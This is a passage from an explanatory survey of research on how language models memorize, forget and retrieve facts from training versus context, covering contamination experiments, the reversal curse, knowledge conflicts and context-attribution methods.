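Reconstruction is the weakest evidence of training exposure, because a model can continue a catalogue of opus numbers without having trained on that catalogue. The sequences that survived the deletion experiments in the previous section, such as the alphabet and the ten times table, are examples of reconstruction. Recollection is the most worrying for privacy because it involves rare text. Its share of all memorized sequences grew from 4.5 percent in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, to 11.3 percent in the largest, with 12 billion. Reconstruction's share barely changed, so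 small models continue simple patterns about as well as large ones.

The recollection figures are probably too high. Prashanth and colleagues checked for only two kinds of pattern, and much of the "recollected" computer code follows other kinds of template. Many of the recollected prose passages are legal or religious texts, which have many slightly different versions. The researchers suggest that the models memorized the small differences between versions, but near-duplicates could also have helped the models reproduce these texts.

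*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* offers a cheap way to set aside text that is merely common. It divides the probability of the suffix after its prefix by the probability of the suffix on its own:

$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}$$

"United States of America" gets a low score because it is fairly probable after almost any prefix. But the ratio can still be high for text that a model could reconstruct without having memorized it. For example, "Op. 4, Op. 5, Op. 6" is much more probable after "Op. 1, Op. 2, Op. 3" than on its own, but the list can be continued just by following the pattern.

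### Forgetting

A model can also lose what it learned from a text as training continues. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks into the training data of new models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and held out another 10,000. The difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions measures the effect of training on the questions.

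The effect of repetition depends heavily on the amount of other training data. A common rule of thumb, named after the model Chinchilla, is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, even a few repetitions had a large effect on the percentage of correct answers.

| Model size (weights) | Held-out questions | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
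| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Bordt and colleagues then trained the smallest model for much longer. They inserted the questions only between the first and second multiples of the Chinchilla amount, which is about 2.5 billion tokens for this model. After one multiple of new data, every level of repetition still raised the score. After five, the model did no better on questions it had trained on 144 times than on questions it had never trained on.

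They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of OLMo-7B. This raised accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of the gain had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and accuracy on the other two was still about 2 points too high.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If $\gamma_i$ is the size of the learning step at update $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of update $t_1$ to the weights at a later update $t_2$ shrinks by the factor

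$$\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

If $\gamma_i\lambda$ is always 0.00003, about 5 percent of the original contribution remains after 100,000 further updates. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this factor implies, and it also occurred without weight decay, though somewhat more slowly. Extrapolating from much smaller models, Bordt and colleagues use the factor to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10 percent of its training data. An early update also influences all the updates that follow, so its effect can outlast its direct contribution.

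Later training does not always erase the effect. The effect remains if too little new data follows, as in the table. When Bordt and colleagues continued training by repeating the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the effect reached zero. Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger effect than questions concentrated near the end. Material added in post-training presumably also lasts, because little training follows it. The experiments did not cover random strings or personal details, and Bordt and colleagues warn against applying the results to privacy.

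Also, "forgotten" here means only that the model is no more accurate on the inserted questions than on the others. Training could still have made the right answers slightly more probable, as it did with "Tromsø" in the first section, but not enough to change which answer the model gives.

Llama 3 70B can recite *Harry Potter*, even though a smaller model forgot a question it had trained on 144 times. Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, which should have given it plenty of time to forget. It probably remembers the novel because copies and quotations of such a famous book occur throughout the training data, so it never goes long without training on some of the text again. Being much larger than the other model probably helps too.

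### Facts and strings

Users mostly care about facts rather than exact wording, and a model can retain the wording of a fact without being able to use the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

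The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. But they correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the second half. Most of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A larger model and more training did not help. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. The models had never trained on questions about these people, so they could not have been reciting the answers.

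To see what had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each fact from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a biography. With one biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to associate the employer with the preceding combination of birth date, university and subject. With five varied biographies per person, a probe could predict the employer almost perfectly before any of the six facts had appeared, so the model had tied the employer to the person's name.

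This is another example of the prefix problem. The first model can supply the employer when given most of the biography, but a question that contains only the name lacks the cues the memory depends on. For example, if the training data contains a single biography of Ilse Varn, a model might complete the biography's last sentence correctly but be unable to say where Varn worked.

Real training data is less uniform than this. Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies for some people also improved answers about people who had only one, so ordinary web text may teach models to store facts in a more usable form. When the original training also included questions about half of the people, the models correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. The near-total failure therefore comes from an extreme case, but it shows that a model can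 recite a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it.

### One fact in several question formats

Ordinary pretrained models show a milder version of the same problem. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 well-known facts, such as the capitals of countries, through 105 checkpoints saved during the training of Olmo 3 7B. It tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, filling in a blank, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

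If all formats drew on one shared store, a fact that the model could produce in one format should soon be available in every other format the model had mastered. Let $E(f,t)$ be the stage at which the model first reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, $E(f,\bar t)$ the earliest stage at which it does so in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the stage at which it can handle format $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts. A shared store then predicts

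$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

The prediction failed in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable combinations, and in 50.3 percent for a model with 32 billion weights. Facts the model could produce when answering an open question or filling in a blank usually carried over better than facts it could only pick from a list. This makes sense because recognizing the right answer among four takes less knowledge than producing it.

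Elhelo and colleagues also searched several other models for the components that support a fact in one format. In tests on countries' official languages, switching off a small set of components reduced accuracy by 29 to 89 percent in the chosen format, but by at most 8 percent on the same facts in other formats. They conclude that models store facts separately for different tasks, with some overlap.

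The evidence that a model can give a fact in one format and fail to give it in another is stronger than the evidence that it stores the fact separately for each format. The search rewarded sets of components that affected one format but not the others. Those components might hold a separate copy of the fact, or they might carry it from a shared store to one kind of answer.

Reasoning before answering can partly make up for such a failure. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the components that support a given format cut accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning seems to draw on components that support other formats.

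A model that answers "I don't know" to "Where was Ilse Varn born?" may therefore still have the birthplace in its weights. Before claiming that it doesn't, a tester should also try a blank to fill in, a list of cities, a prompt that allows reasoning, and the opening of the biography, in case the model can recall the fact only from its original wording. These prompts make guessing easier to different degrees, so the tester should try each one on invented composers who were never in the training data. If the model does no better on Varn than on the invented composers, the claim is much more credible, though a trace too weak to change any answer could remain.

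## How models use trained information and information in the context

If a prompt contains the sentence "Ilse Varn was born in Tromsø", a capable model can say where Varn was born, name Varn when asked who was born in Tromsø, and work out that Varn was born north of the Arctic Circle. A model that saw the sentence only in training may be able to do just the first. Models use different computations to draw on text in their context and associations in their weights.

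### Looking up and recalling

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers representing what it has computed there so far. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens' lists into later ones, and a feed-forward network then updates each list separately.

When the sentence about Varn is in the context, the model can look up the answer:

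1. As the model processes the sentence, attention adds information from earlier words to each token. The numbers at "Tromsø" come to reflect that it follows "Ilse Varn was born in".
2. At the end of the question "Where was Ilse Varn born?", attention compares the current numbers with those at every earlier token and gives most weight to "Tromsø".
3. Attention copies information from that token to the end of the question, which makes "Tromsø" the most probable answer.

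The model can answer "Who was born in Tromsø?" in much the same way, because the numbers at "Tromsø" in the context also carry information about the name before it. If the context contains two relevant sentences, attention can bring information from both to the same position, where later layers combine it.

When the context contains only the question, the answer has to come from the weights. Earlier research, which Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, summarize, traced this kind of recall through three steps:

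1. At the name "Varn", the model adds information that training has associated with the name, such as Norway, composing and Tromsø. Much of this seems to come from the feed-forward networks.
2. Attention carries the relation, here "born", to the end of the question.
3. The model extracts the associated item that fits the relation.

This procedure starts from the name. If the question contains "Tromsø" and asks for the name, the model needs an association from Tromsø to Varn, which training on the sentence may not have created.

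The wording of a question can also prevent recall. Jang and colleagues first trained two copies of a small model on facts about invented countries. One copy saw the facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and dialogue. In the second stage, both copies trained on the same 1,000 new capitals, written only as statements. Both could complete nearly all of the new statements they were tested on. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had trained on, the first copy produced none of the capitals and the second produced 97.7 percent. Making the second stage four times as long did not help the first copy.

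The first copy had nevertheless learned the capitals. When the researchers replaced the numbers just before the answer with those that the statement form produces, its accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. A single shared adjustment raised it to 92.1 percent, so the inserted numbers were not simply supplying each answer. At least some of the failures across question formats in the previous section may also occur because the fact is in the weights but the prompt does not lead the model to it. Similarly, in *MedKIT* (2026), every method of adding medical facts to a model worked less well as the tests moved away from the original task.

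Prompts often require a model both to look up information in the context and to recall information from training. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model has to infer from the examples that it should name a country, then recall from its weights that the Parthenon is in Greece. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, 2026) trained a tiny model on artificial facts of this kind. It learned the facts but scored close to zero on prompts made up of such pairs. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it could also answer for the other half. The fine-tuning had taught it a new way to retrieve facts already in its weights.

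### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of recall is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. One training sentence named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly when prompts followed the order of the training sentences and when they reversed it.

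| Order in the training sentences | Same order in the prompt | Reverse order in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training sentences began with the name, the researchers also checked whether a description made the model assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one. It did not, so they detected no trace of the fact in the reverse direction. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, nor did using a larger dataset or adding other facts in both orders.

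They found a milder asymmetry in GPT-4. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. When the fact was in the context, the models could easily reverse it.

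A model trained on the sentence "Varn was born in Tromsø", about an invented composer, may fail to answer "Who was born in Tromsø?" but answer correctly when the sentence is in its context. Many real people were born in Tromsø, so a fair test would ask the model to choose between Varn and other invented composers.

Later experiments point to word order as the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate the effect of order from the meaning of inverse relations, such as parent and child. Training on both orders largely removed the models' failures, which did not come from misunderstanding these relations. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They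 argue that ordinary training on trillions of tokens does not solve the problem, because a large share of facts are rare and may never appear in both orders.

Training that enables a model to answer reversed questions may still not give it one fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B scored near zero on reversed questions after ordinary training. Training it to restore hidden words raised its accuracy on the invented celebrities to 45 percent, but accuracy fell to zero if the hidden words never included the names that the reversed questions asked for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more related than two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the reverse as a separate association, although the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between the two.

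### The same documents in context and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two routes more systematically by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same documents either through fine-tuning or in its context. They then checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones. The documents used invented people and nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training.

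| Dataset | Example of what the documents state | Example of what the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities | A name, then a description | The name from the description | Nearly perfect in context, near zero after fine-tuning |
| Nonsense comparisons | Femp are more dangerous than glon | Glon are less dangerous than femp | Noticeably better in context |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | All troff are yomp | Much better in context, though fine-tuning beat chance |
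| Animals and objects in 110 categories | Gruds (dogs) are a type of abmes (mammals) | Abmes include gruds | Better in context, though fine-tuning beat chance |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Whatever the description in the question, it always preferred names that fine-tuning had taught it to produce at the end of other sentences. This habit outweighed anything it had learned about the person described.

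The animals and objects formed a larger body of knowledge, spread over 2,200 short articles. Here fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. If the articles state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact may help a model conclude that eagles are birds. Real facts are usually connected to others in this way, so the near-zero score on isolated facts about celebrities probably overstates the problem for well-documented subjects.

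Putting information in the context did not always help. When the articles gave only a category's parent category, the model struggled to infer the rest, both in context and after fine-tuning. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse in context than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words sharply reduced accuracy in context. For the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of the documents in the context, partly because longer contexts caused interference. The comparison with fine-tuning is therefore not exactly matched for those datasets, although many facts occurred in several documents.

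Their remedy uses the model's ability to reason in context to improve its training data. One prompt asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. Another put the whole dataset in the context and asked for the consequences of one document. Fine-tuning on the original documents and these inferences together brought the celebrity score close to the in-context result, and on many of the other tests it did better than the context. For Varn, the added text might include "One composer born in Tromsø is Ilse Varn". This sentence contains no new information, but it gives the model practice in producing the name after the city. (Context distillation, which trains a model to imitate its own answers with the text in view, has a similar aim.)

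Writing out inferences in advance still requires someone to decide which ones to include. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) suggest putting the original text back in the context when a question needs it. They start from an old finding in psychology that rats that had explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty went straight to the food or water once they needed it. Language models, by contrast, mostly learn what helps with the training task. In the experiments, a system that always retrieved the relevant training text overcame many of the resulting failures, provided that training had also taught the model to use information within a single text. Retrieval can therefore be useful even for documents that a model has already trained on.

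### Inferences that no training document states

Training can also teach a model something that no document states. *Taken out of context* (2023) introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning" for using facts from training that are absent from the prompt. A model fine-tuned on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that replies in German, often replied in German when prompted as Pangolin, even though it had seen no examples of this behaviour. The task was harder when one document described the behaviour and another gave the chatbot's alternative name, which was the one used in the prompt.

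*Connecting the Dots* (2024) spread the evidence much more thinly across training examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and hidden cities with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, and the distances contained some random error. No example included the hidden city's real name or covered anything except distance or direction. Yet when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there, the models answered correctly more often than a baseline that accounted for lucky guesses.

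Putting up to 200 of the examples in the context worked much worse, and essentially failed on this task. The comparison favoured fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the tasks to demonstrate learning from training data and did not let the model write out its reasoning. Most of the examples also did not fit in GPT-3.5's small context window. Still, the result makes sense. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves all the distance predictions at once, so training favours it. To get the same benefit, a model given the examples in context would have to work out the location from many distances before producing its first word.

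The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models struggled to combine facts from training, even when the facts appeared next to each other in the training data, but could easily combine facts given in context. These experiments used models that are now old, but they suggest that models are better at accumulating many weak clues about one thing during training than at combining two separately learned facts.

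Suppose a model is trained on thousands of documents that give the distances from Ilse Varn's birthplace to various cities but never name the birthplace. The model might learn that Varn was born in Tromsø, even though a search of the training data would find no text that says so, whether it matched exact words or meaning. So for some facts, training exposure is a property of a whole collection of documents.

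### How much each route can provide

Even when information fits in the context, a model may not use it well. *CL-bench* (February 2026) found that leading models still neglected or misapplied information in their context. They often followed explicit instructions about format but failed when a task required deeper reasoning. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), leading reasoning models were better than open models at using a structure they had inferred from the context, but they did not completely solve the task.

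Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive bounds on what each route can contribute. They measure the gain from new data in bits, where one bit means that the data has doubled the probability of the correct answer. On average, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]=I(Q;Z)+\mathrm{KL}_0-\mathrm{dec}$$

Here $Z$ is the model's memory of the data, held in its weights after fine-tuning or in the numbers it computes from the context. $I(Q;Z)$ is the information this memory contains about $Q$, the test question and its answer. $\mathrm{KL}_0$ is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance by showing that the answers are city names. A context can provide this benefit even if it contains no information about Varn. $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoding loss, which is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best prediction possible from its memory. On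 this account, a reversal failure is largely a decoding loss, because the weights hold the association in one direction but the model cannot use it in the other.

The formula sets an upper limit on the gain from each route. The context cannot provide more information about the answer than the text in the window contains. Fine-tuning can use a dataset of any size, but it cannot provide more information than the trainable weights can store. If the measured gain from one route exceeds the upper limit for the other (after counting the general correction on both sides), the first route must be better, and the second doesn't need to be tested.

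Chlon and Huang tested this on a small transformer, using artificial prediction tasks for which they could calculate the ceilings exactly. With a window of eight examples, the benefit of context stopped growing once the window was full, and fine-tuning overtook it at 128 examples. When all the examples fitted in the window, context outperformed fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. The bounds settled 25 of 64 comparisons, all correctly, and left the rest open. Nobody knows the exact ceilings for ordinary text, so a developer would usually still have to compare context and fine-tuning on test questions.

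When everything fits in the context window, fine-tuning can beat the context by no more than the decoding loss, which is what the model loses by using its context imperfectly. On passages of Shakespeare that fitted in GPT-2's window, fine-tuning did better by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2's decoding loss must have been at least that large. GPT-3.5's failure to identify Paris from 200 distances may be a more extreme case of the same problem.

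### What shapes the balance

Much of the research on why a model relies more on its training or on its context goes back to two 2022 papers by Stephanie Chan and colleagues. In one, small models learned to use their context when items in the training data appeared in bursts and many were rare. Otherwise they tended to store the answers in their weights. Ordinary text has both properties, since an unusual name may occur ten times in one article and hardly anywhere else. The other showed that models generalize differently from information in their weights than from information in their context.

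The length of the training texts also matters. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models on the same 10 billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked with pieces of around 2,048 tokens and then declined. Their explanation is that training stores less information in a model's weights when the preceding text already supplies it. The largest model had 750 million weights, so the best length for a commercial model could be very different.

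A second experiment tested this explanation more directly. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents, and varied how many of the documents came from the question's subject. Models trained with more documents from the subject did better when a helpful document was available, but worse when there was none or when the documents supported a wrong answer. Fine-tuning only the feed-forward networks improved answers without documents. When the researchers fine-tuned only attention, the models made better use of helpful documents but were also misled more by misleading ones. This fits the explanation that models use attention to look up information in the context and feed-forward networks to recall what they learned in training.

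The examples placed in the context during training also affect how a model uses its context later. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for translation and other tasks with worked examples in the context. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from even a closely related one. Models trained with only the most similar examples tended to copy from the context and did worse when it contained nothing similar. Training with a mixture of related and unrelated examples largely avoided both problems.

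Two models could therefore have trained on the same biography of Ilse Varn and still differ in how well they recall it, because one usually had the relevant facts in its context during training. How often those facts were in the context also affects whether a model follows its trained information or the context when the two conflict. The table compares the two ways of using information.

| | Training exposure | Context exposure |
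|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Lasts across conversations, though later training can erase it | Ends when the text leaves the window, unless a saved note or summary brings it back |
| Capacity | Can draw on trillions of tokens, but everything the model learns shares a fixed number of weights | Up to about a million tokens on some current models, with accuracy falling as the window fills |
| Flexibility | Works best for questions that resemble the training text, but can accumulate weak clues from thousands of documents | Usually better for reversing facts and combining a few statements |
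| Cost of removal | Requires retraining or an unlearning method whose success is hard to check | Cheap, but the software must also delete notes and answers based on the text and recompute what follows it |
| Who is affected | Everyone who uses the model | Usually one conversation, or every user of a service if the text is in its system prompt |

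## Finding out which source an answer came from

Suppose a model was trained on a biography of Ilse Varn and also has it in its context when a user asks where Varn was born. The model answers "Tromsø". It could have copied the city from the context or recalled it from its weights, and the answer would look the same. To find out which it did, an investigator has to change something and see what happens to the answer. Anyone who can query the model can change the input, but examining the computation requires access to the weights.

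### The gain from context

The simplest change is to take the passage away. This applies the comparison between closed-book and open-book tests to a single answer. The gain from context is

$$\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, passage})-\log_2 p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

The result is in bits, or doublings of the answer's probability. If the biography raises the probability of "Tromsø" from 0.02 to 0.90, the gain is about 5.5 bits, and the model would hardly ever have given this answer without the passage. If the probability rises from 0.85 to 0.90, the gain is only about 0.08 bits. When a service returns only text, an investigator can estimate both probabilities by asking many times and counting the answers. (Later sections use similar comparisons to test whether a dataset was in the training data, and to examine search agents that may already know the answer.)

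A model may have used the passage even if its gain is only 0.08 bits. No probability can exceed 1, so a model that starts at 0.85 can gain at most 0.23 bits, however it uses the passage. It may have copied "Tromsø" from the biography even though its weights would have supplied the same city without it. When either source is enough, removing one changes little, so a small gain shows only that the model didn't need the passage.

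A large gain needs a check too, because a passage can help without giving the answer. Suppose the investigator blanks out "Tromsø" in the biography, and the rest of the text, which mentions fjords and Norwegian schools, still raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10. Then 2.3 of the 5.5 bits come from these general clues, and only 3.2 from the city's name.

The gain can also be negative. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) selected facts that each model could give correctly without any documents, then asked about them again with one to four irrelevant documents in the context. The prompt instructed the models to use their own knowledge as well, and "unknown" was one of the options. On one dataset, GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50 percent of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B for 55 percent, while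 OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did so for only 6 percent. When the prompt instructed the models to write down what they knew before answering, the rate fell below 5 percent for all of them. The irrelevant text had suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights, so a wrong or missing answer with a passage in the context is poor evidence that the weights lack that knowledge.

### Contradicting what the model learned

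If both sources say "Tromsø", an investigator can make them disagree by editing the biography to say "Bergen". An answer of "Bergen" then points to the passage and "Tromsø" to the weights. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced a measure for such experiments, the memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share for which it gives the substitute. In one passage, they replaced Germany with Taiwan, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They fine-tuned their models to answer questions from passages, and the models gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time after training on one question set and up to 75 percent after training on another.

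Swapping a name in a passage can leave clues to the original, such as a mention of the Washington Monument in a passage that makes London the capital of the USA. So in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write entire false passages. When all the evidence in the context contradicted the trained answer, the memorization ratio of eight models was between 1.7 and 15.8 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. The same models were much more likely to keep their trained answers when the researchers had only swapped names. The ratio was also much higher when the context included a passage supporting the trained answer. With one passage supporting each answer, GPT-4's ratio was 65 percent.

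Differences in set-up explain why these results seem to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares three set-ups, using five models and 450 PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence false claim. In the first condition, the claim came before the question. In the second, it came in the next message after the model had answered. The third used 100 of the questions and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

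| Model | Claim before the question | Claim after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Popular subjects made most models more resistant once they had answered. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6 percent of the questions about the most obscure subjects and 71.0 percent of those about the best known. (The study's discussion gives 94.6 percent for well-known facts, but this contradicts its own results table. It also applies a figure of over 60 percent for suppressed knowledge to three fields, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave it for scientific knowledge only.)

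The low figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 in the last column may not hold for more convincing documents. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also told models to answer from their own knowledge, but used full passages. GPT-5.2 gave the answer it had learned in training 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The model was different, but a single sentence that comes with a warning is probably also much easier to disregard than a coherent article.

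Some of the apparent deference to context occurs because the model has no correct knowledge for the context to override. The five models in the 2026 study answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly on their own. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes the same weakness in the memorization ratio, which is also low when a model never knew the original answer. A fairer test uses only questions that the model can already answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in ten languages in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. When a passage contradicted them, the models kept their correct trained answers 13.4 percent of the time for simple facts and 28.4 percent for questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

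Models thus usually follow fluent false passages, though a sensible instruction can reverse the result. For Varn, an answer of "Bergen" after the edit shows that the model can take the city from the passage when the passage conflicts with its training. This doesn't establish where the original answer came from, because the two sources agreed then and the model might have said "Tromsø" even without the passage. An answer of "Tromsø" after the edit is more informative, provided that nothing else in the context reveals the city, because the model must then have recalled or guessed it. Such answers occurred in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), where the memorization ratio stayed at 2 to 15 percent even after the researchers had altered every passage.

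### Removing parts of the context

With a long context, an investigator may want to know which sentence led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this context attribution. Their method needs the probability that the model gives to a fixed answer, and works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and compute the new probability of the original answer. Repeat this with other selections. In one example, 32 repetitions were enough for 98 sentences.
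3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure sets most coefficients to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter.
4. Use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

The scores measure how much each sentence influenced the answer, whether or not the sentence supports it. Suppose the biography says that Varn studied in Bergen, and the model wrongly answers that Varn was born there. No sentence supports this answer, but removing the sentence about Bergen would make the answer less probable, so the method can find the sentence that led to the error.

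Removing random groups of sentences also helps when the context repeats a fact. If two sentences both give Tromsø as the birthplace, removing either one alone may change nothing, but some of the random groups include both. The model can also have the birthplace stored in its weights, which removing sentences doesn't affect. In that case both sentences may get scores near zero, even if the model read the city from one of them.

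Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured how much this matters in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They built WMDP-Cyber++, a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question has a context of six passages, three from a corpus they used for fine-tuning and three from a corpus they held out. They ran ContextCite and three related methods on three models, before and after fine-tuning.

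The rankings of the passages changed greatly after fine-tuning. Agreement between the old and new rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3. For the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer, the passages' scores also tended to fall. A passage could therefore look less important simply because the model had learned its content. The usual checks on attribution methods don't reveal this problem, because they too remove text and measure the change in probability.

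Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to label each passage as trained on or new. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The task may explain part of this failure, because the labels record where a passage came from, and a model can use a passage in its context even if it has trained on it. The held-out passages may also have been in the models' original training data, which the researchers did not control. The changed rankings are a more serious problem for using attribution scores as evidence. A removal score can still be accurate about the effect of deleting a sentence, even if it is weak evidence of where the knowledge came from.

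### Signals inside the model

Someone with the weights can look for signs of an answer's source in the numbers the model computes while it answers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to do this for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They took names from Wikipedia passages and first checked whether the model could supply each name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the answer had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in. Each example therefore had only one likely source, and the probe learned to tell the two kinds apart.

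On new examples of the same kind, the probe scored about 0.92 at the first token of the answer and up to 0.96 at the end of the name, where 1 is perfect. (The measure is macro-F1, which gives both sources equal importance.) Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored about 0.66, so wording explains some of this success but not most of it. Harder cases gave mixed results:

| Test | Result |
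|---|---|
| Known fact, irrelevant passage | Probe attributed 92% of answers to the weights |
| Known fact, answer appears in an unrelated passage | Score fell to 0.72 |
| Passage contradicts the trained answer | 0.77 to 0.81, depending on the model |
| Known fact, passage also gives the answer | Probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context |

The first result shows that the probe does more than detect whether there is a passage. The last result covers cases like Varn's biography, where either source could supply the answer. Brink and colleagues take it to mean that models mostly use the context in such cases. They may be right, but nobody knows the correct labels for these answers, and the probe was never trained on examples with two possible sources. Its lower score when the answer appears in an unrelated passage suggests that it responds partly to the answer being in the context, whether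 or not the model uses it.

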